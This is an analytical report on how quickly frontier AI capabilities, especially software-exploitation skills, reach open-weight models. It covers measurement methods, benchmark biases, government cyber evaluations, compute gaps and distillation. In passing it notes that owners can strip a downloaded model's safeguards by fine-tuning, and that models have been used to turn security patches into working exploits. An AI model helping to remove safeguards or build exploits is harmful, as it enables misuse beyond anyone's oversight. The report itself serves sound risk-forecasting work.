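# Forecasting how quickly frontier AI capabilities spread to open models that anyone can run

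## What it means for a frontier capability to reach uncontrolled open use

Companies that build large AI models offer them to the public in two main ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on servers they control and sell access through an app or a programming interface (API). Other companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China, publish their models as files that anyone can download, change and run. New capabilities usually appear first in the private models and reach downloadable ones some months later.

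The delay matters to anyone planning defences against misuse. While a capability such as finding flaws in software exists only on one company's servers, that company can watch for abuse, refuse requests and close accounts. Nobody can do any of this once the same capability runs on a stranger's machine. Forecasting when that will happen requires estimating how soon an open model will match the closed one, and how soon after that people will start using it.

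### Weights, and why nobody can take them back

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the slow and costly process of setting them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts from over 30 countries, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs next to nothing. The weights of Kimi K3, a Moonshot model with 2.8 trillion parameters, take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*) and fit on one ordinary hard drive.

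The closed frontier consists of the most capable models whose weights are private, so users can reach them only through the developer's service. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for models whose training data and code are public too. Hardly any prominent model meets that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the full data recipe. The missing data make little difference to the spread of capabilities, because someone who wants to run a model, or retrain it for a new purpose, needs only the weights.

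Licences also matter less than one might expect. Kimi K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Such terms have some force against a business with customers and a bank account, but little against a private user. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence explicitly prohibited it, and Lambert notes that courts have yet to test much of what these licences contain. This report therefore counts a model as open-weight whatever its licence.

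Publication is also permanent. Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, can delist a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* regards delisting as a significant barrier for casual users, but it doesn't remove copies that people have already stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can't repair those copies either. A closed provider can fix a fault for every user at once, whereas a downloaded model stays as it is until its owner replaces it. The owner can also remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples.

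Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. Any precautions therefore have to come before release. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing that model's weights. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights, explaining that the model had become better at finding security holes than planned and needed hardening. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the weights appeared on 28 August, after Z.ai missed an announced date.

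### Four events and two lags

Talk of open models "catching up" runs together four events that can lie months apart.

1. A closed model reaches the capability.
2. An open-weight model matches it.
3. Ordinary users can run that open-weight model.
4. Many of them do.

Kimi K3.1 Pro shows why the first two dates need care. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on a common index of benchmark scores and found that Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, which puts the first event on 1 September. But Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, and using that date instead gives a lag of 52 days. The November date is the right one for questions of control, because a model that people can reach only through its developer's servers is still closed, whatever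 its developer has promised. The September date may be too late, because it marks a public release and, as Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

The third event depends on hardware. Kimi K3 is far too large for a home computer, and Cornelißen gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum for GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues therefore judge that the risk from tampering with the largest open models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. They add that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and publish the result for people without that skill to download, which shortens the wait for everyone else. Others can shrink a model by quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, or train a smaller one that does the same work.

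A model that people can run may still get little use. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of benchmarks. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no one used R1 for economically valuable work, and that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were different because they could do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers were already paying Anthropic for. "No one" is surely too strong, but they are right to distinguish R1's benchmark match in early 2025 from the heavy commercial use of open models in mid-2026, which involved different models.

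The whole delay can be written as a sum:

date of wide use = date of the closed model + capability lag + adoption lag

The capability lag is the time from the first event to the second, and the adoption lag is the time from the second to the fourth. The third event divides the adoption lag into a wait for feasible hardware and a wait for people to start using the model. Separating the two lags is useful because they have different causes and call for different evidence, although the equation is true by definition and predicts nothing. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates the capability lag at about four months on average and six to seven months for cyber capabilities. No comparable standard figure exists for the adoption lag.

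The first open model to match a closed one may never be widely used, because a smaller successor may reach wide use first. If the forecast concerns a capability, it should measure the adoption lag from the first match and count use of every open model at that level. Shortening the capability lag can also lengthen the adoption lag. A developer can match the frontier sooner by building an enormous model, but fewer people can then run it at home, so a short capability lag doesn't guarantee early wide use.

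### The main open releases, 2023 to 2026

Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models begins with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023, followed by Llama 2 that July. For the next year and a half, the best-known open models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. In January 2025, a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, became the leading open model. It was close to the best closed models at step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI had introduced commercially only months before. In August 2025, OpenAI published open weights for the first time since GPT-2 in 2019.

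Three releases in the second half of 2026 brought open models close to the frontier again, and each was available as a service before its weights were published. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Z.ai took two weeks between the same steps with GLM-5.3 in August. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale on 23 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed that they had arrived on Hugging Face. News coverage tends to overlook this interval. The Beijing Municipal Government's web item *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) described Kimi K3 as open source on 18 July, nine days before anyone outside Moonshot could download it. The interval of 11 to 14 days is about a fifth of a 64-day capability lag.

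People can put such a model to use soon after its release. By the end of October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

### Open use that somebody can still control

On the day Kimi K3's weights came out, Willison found seven companies already serving the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests on to many different models. Most charged the same price as Moonshot. Ordinary users could therefore send K3 requests at once and pay by the token, a unit of text equal to about three-quarters of an English word, but almost none of them could run the model on their own equipment.

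When a commercial host runs an open model on its own machines, every request passes through them, so the host can keep logs, filter inputs and outputs, suspend a customer or drop the model. Whether it does so depends on its policy and the law where it operates, but it has the means, much as a closed developer does. Uncontrolled deployment means running a model where no developer or host can monitor, restrict or withdraw its use. Leaving aside stolen weights, uncontrolled deployment is a subset of open use, much of which is under some control.

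The same release can support both hosted and self-run use. The Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3* lists hosted inference providers and also gives the commands for running the model on one's own server. In a middle case, a customer rents a bare machine from a cloud company and loads the weights onto it. No model host sees the requests, but the cloud company can still shut the machine off. This use is unmonitored but not wholly beyond control, so it is best to count it separately.

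The developer can no longer see what happens to the model outside its own service. Tse and colleagues list some substitutes: monitoring altered versions that people post in public, inferring patterns of abuse from what providers see on comparable closed systems, and building fingerprints into the weights so that investigators can trace copies. They concede that indirect monitoring does not close the gap in visibility. This concession carries some weight because three of the framework's contributors work for Z.ai, which publishes open models.

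### What counts as widely run

A capability counts as widely run once the use of open-weight models at that level passes a threshold the forecaster set in advance. The choice of unit for the threshold can shift that date by more than the capability lag.

Take an invented case. A closed model reaches some capability on 1 January, and an open-weight model matches it on 1 May, a capability lag of four months. Suppose an observer could see everything that happened next:

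| Months after the weights came out | Share of routed tokens that month | Downloads so far | Private machines running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 200,000 | 300 |
| 2 | 6% | 500,000 | 900 |
| 3 | 7% | 1,100,000 | 2,000 |
| 6 | 4% | 1,900,000 | 6,000 |
| 9 | 2% | 2,400,000 | 11,000 |

Three forecasters who agree on every fact can still report different delays because they define wide use differently. If wide use means 5% of the tokens passing through a routing service, it begins on 1 July, six months after the closed model. If it means one million downloads, it begins on 1 August, after seven months. If it means 10,000 private machines, it begins on 1 February of the following year, after thirteen months.

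The columns also change differently over time. Routed share falls after the third month, as it would if customers switched to a newer model, and by month six it is back below the 5% threshold. Cumulative downloads cannot fall, even if everyone stops using the files. The number of private machines is still growing at month nine, when the routing figures would suggest that use of the model is declining.

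Real figures also differ. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten models with the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight. The lead was much smaller in its developer survey, where 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones (half used both). In the same survey, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Someone could cite any of these figures as evidence of how far open models have spread.

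The right threshold depends on the harm. For mass-produced fraud, thousands of private machines may be a sensible threshold. If the worry is a single competent group with a dangerous capability, the fourth event hardly matters. The relevant date is then when that group can run the model, which may be the day the weights are released.

### Where the data fit

Benchmark scores date the first two events, and hardware requirements roughly date the third. Three kinds of record each cover a different part of the fourth. Routing telemetry, the records of services such as OpenRouter, counts actual use in tokens, but only use that goes through the router to a hosted model. It therefore measures open use that somebody can still control, and it misses customers who deal with a host directly. One such host, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to Cloutier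 and colleagues. Download counts fall between the third event and the fourth. They show that files moved, which private use requires, but not whether anyone then ran the model, or how much. Hosting data, meaning evidence about the machines on which models run, such as scans for servers that answer over the open internet, come closest to measuring uncontrolled deployment, but they cover only machines that an outsider can detect, which excludes those of careful operators.

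## Measuring how far open models trail the closed frontier

Researchers measure the capability lag from test scores because nobody can directly observe when a model reaches a given level of ability. For each score, they look up when a closed model first achieved it and when an open model first did. Estimates for 2026 range from about two months to about ten. Much of that spread comes from which tests researchers choose and which two dates they compare.

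### Starting and stopping the clock

The threshold method has four steps.

1. Pick a benchmark and mark off a series of scores on it, for example every five percentage points.
2. For each score, start a clock on the day the first closed model to reach it comes out.
3. Stop the clock on the day someone publishes the weights of an open model with at least that score.
4. Record the elapsed time as one measurement of the lag.

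A single open release can close several gaps at once. Suppose closed models passed 40% on a benchmark in January, 45% in March and 50% in June, while the best open model was stuck at 38%. If an open model then scores 52% in August, it closes gaps of seven, five and two months. The two-month gap measures how far the new model is behind the frontier, while the seven-month gap measures how long people who wanted an open model at the 40% level had to wait.

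The method assumes that the benchmark's maintainers tested every model that might have been first to reach a given score. The gap looks too short if they skipped the first closed model, because the recorded closed date is then too late, and too long if they skipped the first open model, because the open date is too late. Analysts therefore have to judge whether the models recorded as first at each score are plausible, and discard the scores where they aren't.

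Luck also biases measurements of the lag. Scores vary from run to run, and the first model to cross a threshold is more likely than most to have had a good run. A model slightly too weak for some score might have a 10% chance of reaching it in any one test, but a 41% chance of reaching it at least once in five independent tests. Benchmarks usually cover more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to cross a threshold early by luck, which makes the lag look longer than it is.

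### Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale. In May 2026, Epoch AI published a table of scores and release dates that is detailed enough to apply the method by hand. When the data ended on 28 May, two of the four lags timed below had not yet ended.

| Closed model | Release date | ECI score | First open model at or above that score | Wait |
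|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 256 days |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 195 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 | None by 28 May 2026 | At least 191 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 158.22 | None by 28 May 2026 | At least 35 days |

Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model than K3, scored 151.60. The closed frontier first reached that level on 18 November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.45, so K2.6 was 153 days, or five months, behind the frontier at release. But an open model took more than eight months to match GPT-5. Both figures are correct, because the first open model to beat GPT-5 did so by 1.6 points, which put it level with a more recent stage of the closed frontier.

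Z.ai's open model GLM-5.1, released on 7 April, had already scored 149.94, which is 0.06 below GPT-5. The index can't resolve a difference that small, since the interval for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.55 to 157.07. Counting this as a tie would shorten the time open models took to match GPT-5 by only 13 days.

GLM-5.1's distance from the frontier is much less stable. It scored 149.94, and the first closed model to score at least that high was GPT-5, released 243 days earlier. If GLM-5.1 had scored 0.28 points higher, the first would have been Gemini 3 Pro, released 140 days earlier. That difference, just 3% of the width of GLM-5.1's error interval, would have cut the lag by more than three months. The lag is this sensitive because the closed frontier rises in steps. The frontier barely moved between August and November 2025, so an open model scoring just below its level in those months looks months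 further behind than one scoring just above it.

The scores of older models can also change from one table to the next. OpenAI's o3 scored 144.16 in the table that Epoch AI published with its October 2025 estimate and 147.27 in the May 2026 table, while GPT-5 stayed at 150.00. The gap between them fell by more than half, although neither model had changed. Anyone checking an old forecast should use the scores that the forecaster had at the time.

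### Looking back and looking forward

The five months for Kimi K2.6 is a backward-looking lag, which measures how long ago the closed frontier was at the level of today's best open model. The eight months for GPT-5 is a forward-looking lag, the time from a given closed model's release until an open model matches it. A defender who has just seen a closed model do something dangerous needs to know the forward-looking lag for that model, but nobody can measure it until an open model catches up.

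Most gaps for recent closed models are censored, meaning that no open model had caught up when the data ended, so we know only their minimum length. Leaving them out makes the lag look too short. Suppose open models match half of all closed models after three months and the other half after nine, for an average lag of six months. If we look only at closed models released in the past six months, and count only those already matched, the average lag is three months, because open models have not yet matched the half that take nine months. The standard remedy is survival analysis, which statisticians developed for data such as patients' lifetimes. It counts each censored gap as lasting at least as long as observed so far.

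Backward-looking estimates date each gap by the release of the open model that closed it. An estimate for April 2026 uses all the gaps that closed that month, so later releases can't change it. But those gaps began months earlier, so the estimate describes how quickly open developers caught up with older closed models. If catching up is becoming harder or easier, the forward-looking lag for today's closed models will be different.

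The backward-looking lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. In Raschka's count of 3 December 2026, which uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 days at release to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Claude Fable 5.2 had meanwhile raised the top closed score to 368, against K3.1 Pro's 337, but this did not affect the lag, which is counted from the day a closed model first passed 337.

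The lag grows each day until the next open improvement, so the average over all days must exceed the lag on release days. If an open model is L days behind at release and the next improvement comes T days later, the average lag over that period is L + T/2. With K3.1 Pro's 64 days and a 90-day wait for a successor, the average would be 109 days. Raschka's release-day figures (95 days for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 71 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) therefore need correcting before they are compared with a daily average.

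Raschka also counted Amazon Ergo, the highest-scoring open model from a US developer, as 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December. K3.1 Pro already scored higher on that index, so Ergo was not the first open model to reach its level. Its lag is some evidence about the American industry but very little about when a capability becomes available to everyone.

### Estimates of general ability

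Epoch AI's four-month average for the capability lag comes from Edwards and Emberson (2026), *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. They tested significance by resampling the benchmark results many times and recalculating the index each time. They treated the open model as having plausibly caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations.

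This rule favors open models because it can count one as level with a closed model that beats it 19 times out of 20. Noisier scores make this more common. When Edwards and Emberson instead required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. Kimi K2.6 fits the stricter figure. The latest record-setting closed model it outscored was GPT-5 Pro, released 195 days earlier. Six months better summarizes how long open models took to overtake closed ones, but four months is the safer assumption for defenders, who lose more by preparing too late than too early.

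The same method gave a lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025. Edwards and Emberson describe the increase to four months as slight, and because old scores have been revised, it is not good evidence of a trend. They warn that their estimate is probably too low whenever closed laboratories hold back stronger models.

They also measured the gap in points and found an average of 8, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That gap changes quickly. Mozilla put it at 5 points on 1 September 2026. The closed record was about 159 in the May table. By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised it to 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

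The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a different statistical model for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) draws on item response theory, a method from school and psychological testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. If model i has ability θᵢ and task j has difficulty δⱼ, the chance of success is

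pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI reports models' ability on a scale where a model succeeds half the time at tasks whose difficulty equals its ability. An extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise the success rate on those tasks from 50% to 91%. Using 15 benchmarks and 35 models, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released about six months earlier.

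The equation gives each model a single level of ability, which hides differences between subjects. GLM-5.2 got 97.8% on a set of mathematics competition problems, slightly above the 95.0% for Anthropic's much stronger Claude Mythos Preview. On a test of rewriting software in another programming language, it got 41.7%, while Mythos Preview got 80.1%. An overall figure like "six months behind" averages subjects with no visible lag and subjects with a long one. In spatial reasoning, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind on a small benchmark about assembling IKEA furniture.

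Cloutier and colleagues object to tracking one index over several years, because each benchmark distinguishes well only between models from its own period. They defined three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), chose separate benchmarks for each, and measured how long open models took to pass particular closed ones. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. The second result agrees with CAISI's, although the two teams used largely different tests.

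For the reasoning era, the measured lag depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Raschka counts 130 days from OpenAI's release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024 to the release of DeepSeek-R1. Cloutier and colleagues count 8.5 months from the same date, because on their benchmarks the January 2025 version of R1 was still 12.1 points short of OpenAI's first reasoning model, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with its May update. Their approach keeps old, saturated tests from distorting the comparison, but the lag can also depend on which eras, models and tests the analysts choose.

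Mozilla measured the lag using time horizons instead of percentage scores. The evaluator METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Fitting trends to METR's data, Mozilla found a lag of about 4.4 months, with closed models' horizons doubling every 5.5 months. At that rate, 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times (2^0.8) as long as the best open one can. But in the same fit, open models' horizons double every 3.9 months, so the lag changes over time and the 4.4-month figure applies to only one moment. Mozilla calls the calculation a "simplified reproduction", and it deserves less weight than the estimates based on CAISI's or Epoch AI's own testing.

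### Estimates for hacking

The most careful measurements are of cyber capabilities, because governments worry about them most. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag with two kinds of test and got different results. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* begins with 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. They range from tasks suited to someone with a technical background and little security training to tasks that require ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

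The second kind of test, a cyber range, is a simulated computer network that the model has to attack from beginning to end without help. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the leading closed model even when it was new.

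AISI's overall estimate of 4 to 7 months comes from these results. Its internal tests had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI gives the cyber ranges less weight because it has few of them, and because a run might stall from poor hacking skills or from an inability to keep a long task going. Why a run stalls hardly matters to someone worried about autonomous attacks, since the attack fails either way, so the seven-month figure is more relevant to them. The ranges overstate every model's ability, open or closed, because they have no active defenders.

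AISI also recorded costs at the developers' advertised prices. A full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI gave each model the same number of tokens, but an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. If V4-Pro's failures vary from run to run, some of those attempts will get further than the average. At equal spending, the lag may therefore be shorter than AISI's figures suggest.

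CAISI's result was nearly the same as the one from AISI's narrow tasks. CAISI fitted a separate ability scale to cyber benchmarks and found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, a model about four months older. Neither result showed whether open models could repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, since GLM-5.2 was well short of both of those models.

GLM-5.3 came much closer to the closed frontier in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked it first among open models on a version of the ECI built from cyber tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give its score as 160 in *The Epoch Brief*, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). They caution that some scores rest on only a few tests. The best closed models had reached 171.

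Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 7 months appears longer than AISI's mostly because it counts back from October, when Epoch AI published the estimate, rather than from 28 August, when GLM-5.3's weights became public. GPT-5.4 came out nearly six months before that release, and GPT-5.5 just over four months before it. Measured from the release date, Epoch AI's scores therefore imply a lag of roughly four to six months, well inside AISI's range.

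Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish unaided. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Its authors work for Anthropic, which competes with open models, but the dates they give are public. Mythos Preview still scores five points higher on Epoch AI's cyber index, at 165, since a model can gain a new kind of ability without being as good at it as the first model that had it. If a harm requires only a working attack, when open models gain the ability matters more than the remaining five points.

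### Private tests, hosting and prompts

The longest estimates come from tests whose questions are secret. An analysis made soon after DeepSeek V4-Pro came out in April 2026 used the threshold method to measure about 110 gaps across eight private and nine public benchmarks. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. In both groups, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has been wider since, whereas AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed.

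The obvious explanation is contamination. A public benchmark's questions can end up in training data, and a model trained on the answers scores above its real ability. Developers can also train a model for a public test without using its questions. Cloutier and colleagues describe how easily developers can build training exercises that closely resemble the benchmark's tasks. If open developers do more of this than closed ones, or filter their data less carefully, public scores will understate the lag.

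CAISI's programming results show the same pattern. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs (75.3% to 81.0%), and by about 36 points on PortBench, CAISI's own private test of rewriting software in another language (41.7% to 78.0%). The two benchmarks involve different work, so contamination may not explain the whole difference. Still, Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, which would mean a lag of two months at most. CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which was already more than four months old.

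Other causes make the private gap look too wide. People who run secret tests on Chinese models often use an outside host instead of the developer's own service, to keep their questions from leaking. Such hosts sometimes introduce small, hard-to-detect errors that lower a model's score. This problem doesn't affect closed models, because evaluators get them from their developers. Some private questions have also reached closed laboratories. OpenAI, for example, had access to part of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. Any advantage this gave would make closed models cross thresholds early. For these reasons, the estimate of 8 to 10 months is more likely too high than too low for the tasks in those benchmarks.

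CAISI dealt with the hosting problem by downloading GLM-5.2's weights and running them on servers it controlled. Before evaluating the model, it checked the installation by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results. Faulty hosting therefore can't explain the model's poor score on PortBench, which makes that score some of the best evidence that public tests understate the lag.

Scores also depend on elicitation, the evaluator's effort to get the best performance out of a model. On the mathematics tests, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a short prompt from Z.ai with instructions for laying out its answers, and scores fell by 5 to 10% without it. AISI made no special effort to tune the open models and expects that it slightly underestimated them as a result. Safeguards can also lower scores, because a refusal counts as a failure even when the model has the skill. To limit this effect, CAISI measured the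 closed models' capabilities with their outer layer of safeguards switched off, and AISI repeated tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro had refused. A published score is therefore closer to a minimum for what a model can do, and an open model's minimum may rise after release as users find better prompts and tools.

Benchmarks of either kind may miss part of what makes a model useful. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose for the agent era, yet they kept using Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better surrounding software and partly to the limits of benchmarks. An attacker who downloaded an open model would also lack the closed developer's tools, and someone would have to build a substitute before the model could complete the work its score suggests it can do.

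## What makes the capability lag longer or shorter

Since 2023, open models have trailed the closed frontier by months rather than years, but that may not continue. The lag depends on how much computing power open developers can afford, how quickly they learn or copy what closed laboratories have worked out, and whether they release the resulting models. Any of these can change independently of the others, and a trend line fitted to past lags cannot predict such a change.

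### Ten times less computing power

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) ranks compute, the processing power for building and running models, as the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. It reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Labs use most of their compute on experiments, so a lab with less money tests fewer ideas and also trains smaller models.

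A company with a tenth of the compute can still catch up, because better methods keep reducing the amount it takes to reach any given level of ability. Suppose that amount falls by a factor of g each year, and a follower has 1/k of the leader's compute. If the follower learns the better methods as they appear, it reaches the leader's present level after

lag in years = ln k / ln g

Growth in the follower's own compute also counts towards g. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, estimates that the compute needed to match a given capability falls by as much as 60-fold a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the compute would be 6.7 months behind. One commenter objects that models such as Grok 3 and Llama used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so the next models to match them seem to save much more compute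 than they would if compared with GPT or Claude. If the true figure is tenfold, the lag is a full year. Most measured lags are well under a year, so either methods are improving at close to the highest estimate or followers have some other help.

Because of the logarithm, changes in compute also have only a weak effect on the lag. If the shortage grew from tenfold to thirtyfold, the lag would grow about three months at the 60-fold rate and about six months at the tenfold rate. Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap has stayed much the same, which would explain why the lag has too, but it lacks good data on total budgets. It doubts that Chinese companies will narrow the gap much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production in China.

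### Methods and people that move between companies

A follower who knows an idea works can skip many of the failed experiments that led to it. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, with little public information about how it worked.

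Even a follower that knew exactly how a frontier model was built would need to complete its own training run, which might take three months. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could learn what they needed by copying.

Published methods also help the leading closed laboratories. Moonshot released a technical report and some infrastructure code with Kimi K3's weights. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports Moonshot's claim that the new design yields 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute. Any closed laboratory can read the same documents, and Moonshot loses this advantage over any that adopts the design.

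Researchers change jobs in both directions. Some have gone from OpenAI to the smaller Mistral, while others have left universities for the richest companies. Early-career pay at OpenAI and Anthropic is about twice DeepSeek's, even after adjusting for the cost of living, so the leaders probably gain at least as much from these moves as they lose. Epoch AI can offer only a distant comparison from economics for the size of such spillovers, which is that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms in a similar field raise their research spending by 10%. That doesn't suggest an effect large enough to offset a tenfold shortage of compute.

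### Distillation and the dispute over its effect

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can pay for an answer once and train on it many times. Unlike published research, distillation mostly helps developers who are behind.

Epoch AI concludes from patchy evidence that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can cut the compute a follower needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. That evidence includes experiments with DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. After distillation from R1, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. The distillation used roughly 4 billion tokens.

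Under the equation above, a threefold saving reduces a tenfold effective shortage to about 3.3-fold, which shortens the lag by 48% whatever the value of g. A fivefold saving shortens it by 70%. These percentages are rough because some of the evidence is about savings in data or model size, which don't convert directly into savings in compute.

US security agencies think distillation matters more than this. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests, often using proxy services that hid who sent them. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and write that it makes development significantly faster and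 cheaper, but they don't quantify the claim.

The agencies state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which implies that copying can be very quick. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*) and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot would have had 37 days to collect the data and train on it. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after R1. The claim is possible only if the agencies mean later versions of DeepSeek's models.

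Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, carried by AsiaOne, November 2026). In one early case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual training examples for a Qwen model. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

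Both sides stand to gain from the answer they give. A three- to fivefold saving would make distillation a large cause, quite possibly the largest, but followers would still depend on the general improvement in methods that the two insiders described.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, may transfer hacking skill less well than coding skill. By Z.ai's figures, Kimi K3 slightly beat Fable 5 on one coding test (88.3% to 88.0%) but scored 32.2% to Fable 5's 78.0% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. CAISI also measured 32% for K3 on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. That would make sense if the American models refused to write attacks, since a model trained on their outputs would then have no examples to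 learn from.

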